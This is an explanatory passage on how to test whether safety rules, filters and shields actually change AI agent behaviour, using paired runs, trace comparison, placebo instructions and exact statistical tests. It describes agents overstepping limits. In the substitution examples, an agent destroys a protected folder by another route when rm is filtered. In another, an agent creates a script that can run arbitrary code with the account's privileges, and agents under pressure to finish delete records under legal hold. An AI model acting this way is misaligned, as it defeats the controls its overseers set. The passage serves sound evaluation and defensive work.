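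Zhang and Guo then examined 1,800 traces from an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B. The two kinds of rewriting affected the first step about equally. From the second step, reasoning drifted further from the original after paraphrases and synonyms than after the other kind. Similarity was 5.6 points lower at step 2 and 9.3 points lower at step 3. Zhang and Guo call this stealth divergence, and a tester who compared only first actions would miss it.

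The evidence for stealth divergence is modest. Zhang and Guo matched steps by number, so an extra early step could lower every later similarity score. The paraphrased runs stayed off the original path only 0.17 steps longer. Among the original ten models, this difference was clear on school maths problems but not on the other two sets of questions. The drift also had little effect on Qwen2.5-14B's answers. Even on the tasks where the researchers expected the largest gap, paraphrases and synonyms changed its answers only about one percentage point more often than the other edits did.

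Coding agents can succeed by very different routes. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that fixed the same bug, one in 10 steps and the other in 49 with repeated failures. The agents used different models and different harnesses, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause of the difference.

The TraceProbe tool sorts actions into nine types, such as reading a file or running a command, and aligns two runs by their longest common subsequence. Actions match only if their types, targets and effects are compatible, so a successful deletion doesn't match one that a filter blocked, even if the two requests have the same name and arguments. TraceProbe groups neighbouring unmatched or reordered actions into divergence spans, so a ten-step detour counts as one difference rather than ten.

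Shu and colleagues applied it to 2,500 runs from five combinations of model and harness. When they compared failed and successful runs of the same task, file choice was usually the most common difference, or tied for it. With GPT-5.4 in two harnesses, file choice differed in 95% of these comparisons. But it also differed in 93% of the broader comparisons between the same two harnesses, so this difference does little to explain why the runs failed. With Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 38.5% and 18.6%, which is better evidence of a link with failure.

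The choice of reference run can also affect the result. When the researchers used the shortest successful run as the reference instead, their rating of file choice changed in 0.69% of comparisons, but their rating of edit stability, which covers repeated rewrites and failed actions, changed in 22.1%. In a constraint test, the unconstrained run with the same seed is the natural reference, and the tester should choose it before looking at the results.

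Similar actions make similar outcomes more likely but don't guarantee them. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of 100 simulated household tasks. In 39 tasks, all eight runs had the same outcome. For each task, they measured the average edit distance between the first ten actions of each pair of runs. It was below 0.12 for 21 tasks, and in 17 of these all eight runs had the same outcome. In the other four, the agent searched drawers in the same order each time but succeeded in only some runs. In the remaining 22 tasks where all eight runs had the same outcome, the first ten actions were less similar.

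### Four combinations of actions and outcomes

In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) counted how often actions and outcomes changed together. They damaged information from files, for example by swapping table columns or blurring images, and compared 614 damaged runs with clean runs of the same tasks. For each step, they recorded details such as which tool ran and whether it succeeded, but not the wording or content.

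| Actions | Outcomes | Share of pairs in the study | What the combination could mean for a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 4.5% | The agent never reached a forbidden choice, or it ignored the rule |
| Different | Same | 40.3% | The agent took a harmless detour, reached the forbidden result another way, or varied by chance |
| Same | Different | 15.3% | A filter blocked one of two identical requests, or the comparison missed a difference |
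| Different | Different | 39.9% | The rule changed the result, or an unrelated early difference did |

The percentages describe damaged files, so they don't predict how often a safety rule would produce each combination.

In one pair, symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells lengthened the run from three steps to nine without changing the answer. Detours like this used a median of 1.5 times as many tokens as the clean run. A rule can also make an agent slower or more expensive without changing its results, and a test that compares only outcomes would miss this.

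Pairs with the same actions but different outcomes need the closest check. If two runs start from the same state, share the environment's random numbers, and make the same calls with the same arguments, they must end in the same state unless a filter treats the calls differently. If they don't, the test has left some source of chance uncontrolled. More often, the comparison is too coarse and leaves out content that differs between the runs. In one of Mazhar and colleagues' pairs, both runs used the same tools in the same order, but a watermark on an image led the agent to leave fractions out of its answer.

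The researchers also repeated clean runs of 20 tasks five times each. The median normalised edit distance between repeats was 0 and the mean was 0.05, so their noise floor for actions was low. A constraint test also needs a noise floor for outcomes. The tester can get both by counting the pairs in each of the four combinations twice, once for pairs with and without the rule and once for pairs of the unchanged agent. A later worked test checks whether the two sets of counts differ by more than chance.

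A small difference in action probabilities does put a limit on the difference in outcomes. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) proves this for two agents that start from the same state in the same environment. Let εₜ be the largest total variation distance between their action probabilities at step t, over all histories that both could reach. After K steps, the total variation distance between their complete runs is at most

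1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_K)

The difference between the two agents' failure rates can't exceed this value. With 40 actions and a distance of 0.5% at each, the limit is about 18 percentage points. A tester who measures only routine steps could calculate a limit that is far too low, since the rule may matter at a single decision where the distance is 30%. The theorem gives no lower limit, because even completely different actions can lead to the same outcome.

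### Substitution: the same result by a permitted route

Substitution occurs when a rule stops one action but the agent reaches the forbidden result another way. For example, if a filter blocks `rm`, the agent might delete a folder with a Python command or overwrite its files with empty ones. The constrained and unconstrained runs then differ in their actions, but the folder's contents are lost in both.

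Invented figures for 100 runs of each arm show how misleading a count of actions can be:

| | No filter | Filter on `rm` |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that delete the folder with `rm` | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that destroy its contents another way | 0 | 17 |
| Runs that end with the contents gone | 20 | 17 |
| Runs that complete the repair | 70 | 70 |

The first row makes the filter look completely effective, but the filter saved the folder in only three more runs. The second row shows that the agent switched methods. A tester can't use the last row to tell substitution from a harmless detour, such as moving the folder aside, because the repair succeeds equally often in both arms. The tester therefore needs to record the forbidden result separately from the success of the task.

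An audit of tool calls may miss a substitution. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) checked every request to change data in 5,825 runs of business tasks, and notes that such an audit covers the agent's requests and the platform's replies but not the final state of the data. On 12 tasks, one agent's most frequent change was to create a script that could run any code on the server with the account's privileges. A log would list this as creating a record, even if the script then deleted other records.

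Comparing the state before and after the run would reveal those deletions, but can miss harm that comes later or doesn't last. An agent that obeys "never delete files" by moving a folder to temporary storage may lose it when the computer restarts. An agent could delete a customer's records and restore them before the run ends, leaving the same final state as a run that never touched them. To catch both cases, the tester can log every change during the run and check the protected files again after a restart.

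## Experiments on agents with and without a safety constraint

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Researchers in this field compared agents with and without safety limits well before language-model agents existed, and they can define exactly when a limit binds.

### When a cost limit binds

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action, which brings a reward and possibly a cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the general form. With a single limit d, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

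maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost.

Suppose the coding agent can either delete the outdated folder, which earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 1, or move it, which earns 6 and has a cost of 0. Without a limit, the agent always deletes the folder. With average cost limited to 0.2, it does best by deleting it in 20% of runs and moving it in the rest, for an average reward of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8. According to the survey, a limit can require this kind of mixture because neither action alone uses the limit exactly.

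The Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a price per unit of cost. The agent then maximises

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

At λ = 4, deleting is worth 10 − 4 = 6, the same as moving. The agent always deletes when λ is lower and never deletes when it is higher. λ is also the rate at which the average reward rises as the limit d is loosened, so raising d from 0.20 to 0.21 adds 0.04.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, with the right penalty weight λ, the highest value of L equals the best reward possible under the limit. In the example, the highest value of L is 7.6 at λ = 3 and 7 at λ = 5, and it reaches its minimum of 6.8 at λ = 4. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this weight determines the policy. At λ = 4 every mixture of the two actions gives L = 6.8, so the weight alone doesn't make the agent delete in exactly 20% of runs.

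At the best policy, the price and the unused part of the limit satisfy a rule called complementary slackness:

λ × (d − J_C) = 0

Either the agent uses the whole limit or the price is zero.

| Limit | Reward for deleting | Best policy | Unused limit | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | Deletes in 20% of runs | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | Deletes in 50% of runs | 0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 10 | Always deletes | 0.5 | 0 |
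| 0.2 | 5 | Never deletes | 0.2 | 0 |

The limit changes nothing in the last two rows. It is too loose in one, and in the other the agent prefers to move the folder anyway.

### A positive price in training

Training software has to find λ during training. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the agent quickly and λ slowly, raising λ until the agent meets the limit. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the common form of this method, in which an ordinary learning algorithm trains on the reward minus λ times the cost. A positive λ at the end of training is only weak evidence that the limit changed what the agent did in a particular deployed run.

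One reason is that λ describes an average over the training tasks. With a limit of 0.2 and shared random numbers, the unconstrained agent deletes the folder in every run and the constrained agent does so in 20% of them, so that share of pairs is identical even though λ is 4. If most tasks in deployment have no folder to delete, nearly all pairs could be identical.

The multiplier can also be positive when removing the limit would change nothing. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) calls a constraint active when the cost equals the limit. If the limit in the example is exactly 1, the constraint is active for an agent that always deletes, because its cost is also 1. Any λ between 0 and 4 then satisfies complementary slackness and leaves "always delete" as a best policy.

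The size of λ also doesn't measure the change in behaviour, because λ depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 raises λ from 4 to 40 but doesn't change the agent's choices.

### Filters and cost limits in simulated robots

Much of the experimental work uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, or its 2023 successor, Safety Gymnasium. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a simulated car on two of the newer tasks. In one, the car had to drive to a goal without hitting any of four pillars. In the other, it had to circle as fast as it could inside a square wall. Hitting a pillar or crossing the wall counted as a violation.

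They compared four arms, with five training seeds each:

- **No filter:** a standard learning algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC).
- **Cost limit:** constrained policy optimization (CPO), a 2017 method that trains the agent to keep its expected cost below a budget.
- **Value-based filter:** SAC with a filter that uses a learned estimate of whether each proposed action is safe.
- **Rollout-based filter:** SAC with a filter that simulates the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allows the action only if the car can still reach a known safe state, such as a standstill.

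The agent with the rollout-based filter had no violations in training on either task. The agent with the value-based filter had some, but fewer than CPO and plain SAC, which had no filter. CPO had the most on the goal task, and plain SAC had the most on the circling task. Both filtered agents ended with at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones, and on the circling task the agent with the rollout-based filter earned clearly more than any other.

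Oh and colleagues also prove that an ideal filter, which blocks an action only when it would make a later failure unavoidable, doesn't lower the best long-run reward a safe agent can get. The filtered agent can still get less than an unconstrained one. In the folder example, an agent with a filter on deletion can get a reward of 6, the most a safe agent can get, while an unconstrained agent gets 10.

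The arm without a filter was also partly constrained, because a violation ended the episode and the car lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards. Its violations levelled off as it learned to avoid them. The comparison may therefore understate how much a filter changes an agent that faces no such penalty. The walls and pillars stayed in the same places, but the car's starting position was random. Oh and colleagues describe their seeds as independent and do not report that the arms shared starting positions. They compare averages over five seeds, not matched pairs.

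*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise compares averages over five runs. Its filters, called shields, calculate the risk of every action in advance and block any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. In a task with slippery ground next to lava, shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% allowed only a few violations. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training, so a test that measured only reward would have missed the shield's main effect. In another task, where the agent had to avoid an adversary, the unshielded agent earned little reward and the adversary kept catching it.

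### Reading a filter's log

The easiest way to measure a shield is to count how often it interferes. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines interference separately for two kinds of shield. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen, and interferes when it overwrites that action. A pre-shield removes unsafe options before the agent chooses, and interferes when the agent would otherwise have picked one of them. A post-shield's log records every interference, but a pre-shield's log can do so only if the software also computes what the agent would have chosen without the restriction. This is simple with Gumbel-max sampling, because the software can reuse the same noise to compute the unrestricted choice.

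Intervention counts from different filters aren't comparable, even if the filters enforce the same rule. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared three designs. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, projection changes it to the nearest safe one, and masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions. Projection intervened more often than replacement.

Many of the interventions in a log can also come from a single unsafe plan, so fifty interventions may not mean fifty separate dangers. Oh and colleagues and *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) both describe chattering, in which an agent that doesn't take the filter into account keeps attempting the same unsafe move and the filter keeps stopping it.

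The number of corrections a safety filter makes often falls as the agent learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter made large corrections to a drifting car early in training and fewer later on. In a log of only the last episodes, the filter would seem to have hardly mattered, even though the agent had learned to drive with its help. Finding out whether the agent would have learned the same habits without the filter requires training a second agent without it.

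Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, give a good example of how little one can learn from a log with few filter corrections. They kept a projection filter on in every arm and varied whether the agent received a reward penalty for each correction, which grew with the size of the correction. The four tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives averages for one learning algorithm, TD3, with the strongest penalty. A return is the total reward, and values closer to zero are better.

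| Task | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, penalty | Return, no penalty | Return, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Quadrotor | 194.2 | 45.9 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Obstacles | 83.9 | 97.5 | −34.2 | −48.1 |
| Building energy | 17.2 | 0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |

In the pendulum task, the filter almost never intervened in either arm, yet the agent with the penalty for interventions did much worse. This doesn't show in its log, because the penalty had changed the actions the agent proposed. Similarly, in the building task, interventions fell to zero and the return got slightly worse, but returns varied by about 8 within each arm, so that drop is less certain. In the obstacle task, the filter intervened more often in the arm with the penalty.

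Markgraf and colleagues trained seven agents per arm and evaluated each on ten random seeds. Some indirect evidence suggests that at least some arms shared seeds. For a second algorithm, A2C, the paper proves that two ways of integrating the filter lead to identical training if the agents start with the same weights, and both methods have the same averages and standard deviations throughout the results. But one column of the building results is also the same for A2C and TD3, which looks like a copying error, so the matching numbers don't prove that the arms shared seeds.

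### Agents that adapt to the filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested adaptation directly by flying the same simulated drones with and without a filter. The drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. Some agents had trained with no safety measures, while others had trained with the filter on, a penalty for corrections, and starting states that the filter had approved. The highest possible score was 250.

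| | Flown with the filter | Flown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without safety measures | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Trained with the filter | 214.1 | 31.2 |

Adding the filter lowers the first agent's score by 22 points, while removing it lowers the second agent's score by 183. The second agent had learned to rely on the filter's corrections and could barely follow the path without them.

A tester who switched off the second agent's filter would learn that the deployed system depends on it. The test would not show how an agent that never had a filter would fly. That agent scored 222.1, as shown in the top row, and an agent that trains and flies with the filter scores only 8 points lower. Since "the agent without the constraint" can mean either an agent whose filter has been switched off or one that never had a filter, the tester has to say which one the test uses.

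A stronger penalty on corrections reduced the agents' dependence on the filter. With ten times the penalty weight, the average score was 210.7 both with and without the filter, though results varied much more without it. Even so, every agent broke the safety limits when it flew without the filter.

This study comes close to a paired design. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained each kind of agent with five seeds and tested every agent from the same 100 starting states. The training seeds and starting states were the only sources of randomness, so two flights of one agent from the same state, one with the filter and one without, make a proper pair. However, the table reports the average and spread for each arm, not for the differences within pairs.

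### A predictive guardrail for language-model agents

Pandya and colleagues applied this kind of filter to language-model agents. They trained a small Llama model, with one billion parameters, on what happened several steps after an action, so that it could predict a violation and suggest a way to avoid it. They tested it in simulations of steering a car, trimming a shopping cart to fit a budget, and advising a driver.

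In some of the tests, the guardrail makes every decision, so they compare two different agents rather than one agent with and without a constraint. In the driving task, the guardrail reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 31.7% for GPT-4o. A version of the guardrail that could read the simulator's exact state did so in 85.2%.

In other tests, the guardrail intervened only when it predicted a failure. Pandya and colleagues used it to protect three Llama models of different sizes in the driving task, and it gave the highest success rate with all three. Another guardrail, based on the safety classifier LlamaGuard, had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped the simulation before a crash, and it didn't raise the success rate. Giving it a recovery policy helped little, because its monitor predicted only one step ahead and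 often triggered too late for the car to turn away.

The advice setting has the most complete figures for runs with and without the guardrail. A Llama model played the driver, either with no particular character or as someone who listens only to urgent warnings. The "neither" column is calculated from the other two outcomes.

| Driver | Guardrail | Reached goal | Failed | Neither | Steps with an intervention |
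|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 44.9% | 54.7% | 0.4% | – |
| Ordinary | Yes | 64.2% | 25.4% | 10.4% | 62.1% |
| Heeds only urgency | No | 26.4% | 67.8% | 5.8% | – |
| Heeds only urgency | Yes | 41.6% | 57.1% | 1.3% | 72.4% |

The guardrail intervened more often with the second driver than with the ordinary one but prevented fewer failures, so intervention rates would be a poor guide to its benefit. It lowered the failure rate by 11 points with the second driver and 29 points with the ordinary driver. About a third of the failures it prevented with the ordinary driver became runs that never reached the goal.

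In this setting, the guardrail also had the correct steering action in its prompt, so the test measured whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could identify the right action. The driver in the other arm received no advice. A placebo arm, with neutral messages at the same moments, would show how much of the gain came from the content of the advice.

A log of interventions omits dangers that the guardrail does not detect. In the driving task, the monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy could not have saved the car.

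How much of this could be chance depends on the setting. Pandya and colleagues used a driving simulator with two fixed obstacles and no randomness in the car's movement, so it needs no environment seed once the starting position is set. In the shopping task, all the models began with the same eight carts. The researchers do not describe sharing the models' sampling noise between arms, so at most, the arms had the same environment.

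Eight carts is also a very small sample. The guardrail met the budget on seven of them, and the best unmodified Llama model did so on five. Even if the guardrail succeeded wherever Llama did, the two would differ on only two carts. If they were equally good, two such differences would favor the same system half the time.

### The first difference and the one that mattered

In one shopping example from Pandya and colleagues, three agents worked on the same cart of seven items worth $469.89. The budget was $50, and each agent could remove at most five items.

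| Removal | Llama (8 billion parameters) | Guardrail | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $68.50 | $14.47 | $209.99 |
| 2 | $23.95 | $68.50 | $101.99 |
| 3 | $14.47 | $209.99 | $68.50 |
| 4 | $34.00 | $34.00 | $34.00 |
| 5 | $209.99 | $101.99 | $14.47 |
| Final total | $118.98 | $40.94 | $40.94 |

The guardrail and GPT-4o differ at the first removal but remove the same five items, so the difference did not affect the result. Llama also differs from the guardrail at the first removal, but that choice was harmless too, since the guardrail removed the same $68.50 item one step later.

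Llama could still have met the budget after its second removal. After the third, the two cheapest items left in the cart cost $34.00 and $16.99. Their total of $50.99 was 99 cents over the budget, so no later choice could have met it. The first divergence was at step 1, but the mistake that decided the outcome was at step 3.

### Splitting a run wherever two policies differ

A paired rollout finds the first difference, but after that the two agents face different situations. One way to find later differences is to put both agents in the same situation again. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) does this to explain how a new policy differs from an old one.

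Their method looks for diverging states, which have to meet two conditions:

1. The policies' most likely actions differ, or the probabilities of those actions differ by more than a set threshold.
2. The most likely next states differ, or their probabilities differ by more than a second threshold.

The second condition removes differences that have no consequences. In the paper's toy example, the two policies choose different actions in the first state, but both actions lead to the same place, so the method ignores this difference.

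The probability thresholds let the method detect some changes that a temperature-zero test would miss. If a rule makes an agent move a folder 95% of the time instead of 70%, the most likely action stays the same, but the change exceeds a threshold of 10 percentage points. The method would still miss a rule that lowers the probability of a deletion from 5% to zero.

When the software reaches a diverging state, it splits the run into two branches, one continuing with the old policy's action and the other with the new policy's. Both branches split again at the next diverging state. The software then groups similar states and estimates whether the new choices make the user's chosen outcomes better or worse, or whether the effect is too uncertain to tell. In a navigation task, it listed a few places where the higher-reward policy turned north instead of east or east instead of south. It also found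 that this policy spent less time in the region where the user wanted the agent to stay.

If every branch splits in two at each decision, the number of runs grows exponentially, from one to 1,024 (2¹⁰) after ten decisions and more than a million after twenty. Yao and colleagues therefore limit the number of splits, and found that a small limit often covered enough diverging states. They split early because they expect early differences to affect the outcome most. The shopping cart is a counterexample, since the first two removals did no harm.

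The tests used an 11-state puzzle and a two-dimensional map. For a language-model agent, every split would require copying the files, the context and any simulated user, and each branch could run for hours. A tester could limit the number of splits by splitting only where the agent is about to take an action that the rule might forbid, but would then miss a harmless-looking choice that makes a later violation unavoidable.

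The paper also uses a constrained decision process to design new policies. The constraint counts each departure from the old policy and limits the expected number. Raising the limit step by step shows which changes bring the most reward.

### Adding and removing an instruction

An instruction is the easiest constraint to remove, since the tester only has to delete a sentence. In Ying and colleagues' office tasks, restoring the rule cut violations from 62% of runs to none, an effect large enough to detect without shared seeds. If the rule had no effect, ten independent runs at the 62% rate would all avoid a violation only about 0.006% of the time. Shared seeds are more useful for smaller effects, such as a drop in violations from 8% to 5%. Surio and colleagues reused sampling noise with their search agents, but they were testing a changed decision rather than a safety instruction.

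*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) instead varies the pressure on the agent while the safety rule stays in place. In one of its three tasks, the agent has to bring a record store below a size limit. Deleting everything the instructions allow is not enough, so the agent can reach the target only by breaking the rule and deleting records under a legal hold. A higher completion rate therefore means more violations.

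In one condition, the software adds a line urging the agent to finish and repeats the demand up to six times if the agent tries to stop. A second condition leaves out these demands but, according to the study, still puts some pressure on the agent, because the standard agent software already encourages it to complete its work. Four more conditions keep the extra demands and add a simulated user who is silent, agrees, delegates or asks for reasons. None of the user's messages mentions safety. The silent user is close to a placebo, because it has the same place in the conversation but neither encourages nor questions the agent.

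Each episode starts in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the computer environment, so files from one episode can't affect the next. This controls the starting state but not the model's sampling.

The same design could test the safety instruction itself. The tester would run the agent with and without the instruction at each level of pressure, because an instruction that seems unnecessary when nobody is pushing the agent to finish might prevent many deletions under repeated demands.

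## A complete paired test, worked through with numbers

In this example, a tester wants to know whether the instruction "Never delete files that you did not create" changes the behavior of a coding agent that repairs programs. The results are invented, but the calculations would be the same for a real agent. The model has open weights, so the tester can set its sampling seed. The server is in deterministic mode, but the runs are spread over two kinds of chip, so some numerical noise remains.

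The test uses 200 tasks, each with its own new seed. The tester runs each task-seed pair once in each of the four arms, for 800 runs in total. A run counts as a violation if the contents of a protected file are lost when it ends, whatever command the agent used. Moving the file doesn't count.

### The four arms

| Arm | Added to the prompt | What a difference from the unconstrained arm can reflect |
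|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Nothing | – |
| Exact repeat | Nothing | Chance that the tester failed to control |
| Placebo | "Never use headings that you did not number" | Leftover chance, plus the effect of adding any instruction of this form |
| Constraint | "Never delete files that you did not create" | Both of these, plus the effect of the rule itself |

The exact repeat can't replace the placebo, because a tester with only the repeat could easily mistake sensitivity to wording for an effect of the rule. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed details in medical questions, such as the patient's gender or how emotional the language was, and checked whether two Llama models gave different advice. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the answers changed more than when the researchers repeated the same question. But in 12 of those 14, they changed no more than after a harmless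 rewording. The two checks used different statistics, so rewording may not explain all 12 cases.

The placebo should be an instruction that matches the rule in length and position. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of a question's tokens, one kind of advice changed in 6% of cases, compared with 14% when they reworded 60%. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated financial agents, matched length and position but used a legal notice instead of an instruction. Here, the rule and the placebo each have eight words and the form "Never … that you did not …", and the tester checks that they also have the same number of tokens.

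A test that uses only one wording of the rule can't show whether the result holds for other wordings. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), rewording a prompt without changing its meaning cut one model's probing of its boundaries from about three turns per run to almost none. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of shopping agents, tested 24 rewordings of an instruction and, separately, eight placebo edits to irrelevant details. A tester with 200 tasks could write five versions of the rule, each with a matching placebo, and use each pair on 40 tasks.

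### When the runs diverge

The tester compares each of the other three arms with the unconstrained arm and records how many pairs of runs are still identical at each point.

| Compared with the unconstrained arm | Same first 100 tokens | Same first 5 tool calls | Same first 10 tool calls | Same tool calls to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 97% | 95% | 92% | 88% |
| Placebo | 30% | 72% | 52% | 35% |
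| Constraint | 27% | 68% | 41% | 22% |

By token 100, 73% of the constraint pairs have diverged, but so have 70% of the placebo pairs, so most of these early differences probably come from adding a sentence of any kind. Only 3% of the exact repeats have diverged, so numerical noise explains very little.

The placebo and constraint curves separate more clearly when the tester compares tool calls. By the tenth call, which the tester chose in advance as the point of comparison, 118 constraint runs and 96 placebo runs have diverged from the unconstrained run. In 52 tasks only the constraint run has diverged, and in 30 only the placebo run has. The test in the next part gives a p-value of about 0.02 for this split, so the rule probably changes the agent's actions more than this placebo does. Two irrelevant instructions could also differ in how much they change the agent's actions, and the tester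 would need a second placebo to measure that difference. The curves don't show whether the changes made the agent safer.

### The exact test on discordant pairs

The outcomes of the unconstrained and constrained runs are as follows:

| | Violation with the rule | No violation with the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Violation without the rule** | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| **No violation without the rule** | 6 | 154 | 160 |
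| **Total** | 22 | 178 | 200 |

The exact form of McNemar's test uses only the 30 discordant pairs, in which one of the two runs has a violation and the other doesn't. If the rule had no effect on violations, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that 30 fair coins would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 6:

p = 2 × [C(30, 0) + C(30, 1) + … + C(30, 6)] / 2³⁰

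Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 30, and the 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. The sum in brackets is 768,212 and 2³⁰ is 1,073,741,824, so p is about 0.0014.

The number of discordant pairs limits how small p can be. With five, p can't fall below 0.06 even if all five favour the same arm. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, where a new method fixes eight and breaks one, so p is about 0.04. Many discordant pairs don't guarantee an effect, though. In one comparison of two language models, Kotawala reports 241 questions that exactly one model answered correctly, split 121 to 120.

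The test shows a difference but doesn't measure its size. Violations fell from 40 to 22, a drop of 18 in 200 pairs, or 9 percentage points. The variance per pair, using the formula for paired yes/no outcomes, is 30/200 − 0.09² = 0.1419. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.7 points, so the 95% interval for the drop is about 4 to 14 points.

If the tester had treated the arms as independent, the variance would have been 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.2579. The standard error would have been 3.6 points and the interval 2 to 16 points. Independent runs would need about 363 tasks per arm to match the precision of these 200 pairs.

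Six violations occurred only with the rule, so it would be wrong to report that the rule prevented 24 violations. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) gives a real example from teams of AI agents, in which one agent acts after receiving a recommendation from the others. Hiding the recommendation removed 209 of 218 violations but introduced 31 in cases that had none before, for a net reduction of 178 out of 959 cases.

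### Comparing the rule with the placebo directly

In the invented test, 14 task-seed pairs have a violation only without the placebo and 12 have one only with it. The violation rate is therefore one percentage point lower with the placebo, with a p-value of about 0.85. Since the rule's effect is significant and the placebo's is not, the tester might conclude that the rule works.

This reasoning is unreliable. Suppose the split had been 21 to 9 for the rule and 20 to 10 for the placebo. The p-values would be 0.04 and 0.10, so only the rule would pass the usual 5% threshold. But the rule would have lowered violations by 12 and the placebo by 10, a difference of only 2.

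The tester should instead compare the constraint arm with the placebo arm, using the same test:

| | Violation with the rule | No violation with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Violation with the placebo** | 14 | 24 |
| **No violation with the placebo** | 8 | 154 |

There are now 32 discordant pairs, split 24 to 8, and p is about 0.007. The rule lowers the violation rate by 8 percentage points relative to the placebo, with a standard error of 2.8 points and a 95% interval of about 3 to 13 points. This is better evidence that the content of the rule matters.

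The placebo also helps to explain the six violations that occurred only with the rule. This instruction about headings changed the outcome in 26 tasks, in both directions, while the exact repeat changed it in only five. Many of the 30 changes under the rule may therefore have happened because adding any text can alter a run.

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested whether small models can use information about their errors to repair code. Under a decision rule set before the test, a method had to beat the untreated model and then a placebo of the same form. Models solved 10 of 40 hard tasks with real error information in the prompt and 12 with the placebo. Models trained on real error information solved eight, the same number as the untrained model, and those trained on mismatched errors solved 10.

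That last arm suggests a placebo for constraints applied in training. A tester could train another model the same way but penalize randomly chosen runs instead of those with a deletion.

### Reading the results

The tester can now compare the results with decision rules written before the runs.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The constraint arm differs from the unconstrained arm no more than the exact repeat does | No effect beyond noise detected |
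| It differs more than the exact repeat, but no more than the placebo does | An effect that any added text might have |
| Its actions change more than the placebo's, but its violation rate is no different from the placebo's | Changed actions with no detected change in violations; check for detours and substitution |
| It has fewer violations than both the unconstrained and placebo arms | A binding constraint |
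| The unconstrained arm has no violations | Uninformative about whether the constraint binds |

The invented rule meets the conditions for a binding constraint, but it is far from a complete safeguard because 22 runs still ended with a protected file lost.

A test can detect no difference even when there is one. With 200 pairs, about 15% of them discordant, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true change of just under 8 points, but it would often miss a change of 3 points. To claim that a rule has no important effect, the tester has to decide in advance how large a change would matter, for example 2 points, and show that the whole confidence interval lies between −2 and +2 points.

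The tester should also compare how often the agent completes its task, because an agent can avoid deleting files by doing nothing. Zhu tested two safety instructions on 192 cases and compared each with a fresh run of the original prompt. Telling the agent not to treat recommendations as authoritative lowered violations by 9.4 points, but also lowered success on harmless versions of the tasks by 17.7 points. Telling it to check the requirements before acting lowered each by 8.9 points. Neither instruction had its own placebo, so some of the effect could come from adding any text to the prompt.

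### When the unconstrained agent never breaks the rule

If none of the 200 unconstrained runs had included an attempt to delete a protected file, the count would already have been zero. The rule could not have lowered it, so the test could not have shown whether the rule binds.

It would still put an upper limit on how often the unconstrained agent attempts a violation. If the true rate is r, the probability of no attempts in 200 independent runs is (1 − r)²⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

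r = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

The data are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, or about 150 attempts over 10,000 runs in use. When no run contains an attempt, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

Repeating the same few tasks doesn't lower the limit as quickly as adding new tasks does. Zhu observed no violations in 240 cases of one kind, but these came from only 12 tasks, and Zhu warns that the underlying risk may not be zero. The limit would be 1.2% if all 240 cases were independent, but 22% if repeats of a task always had the same result, because there would then be only 12 independent observations.

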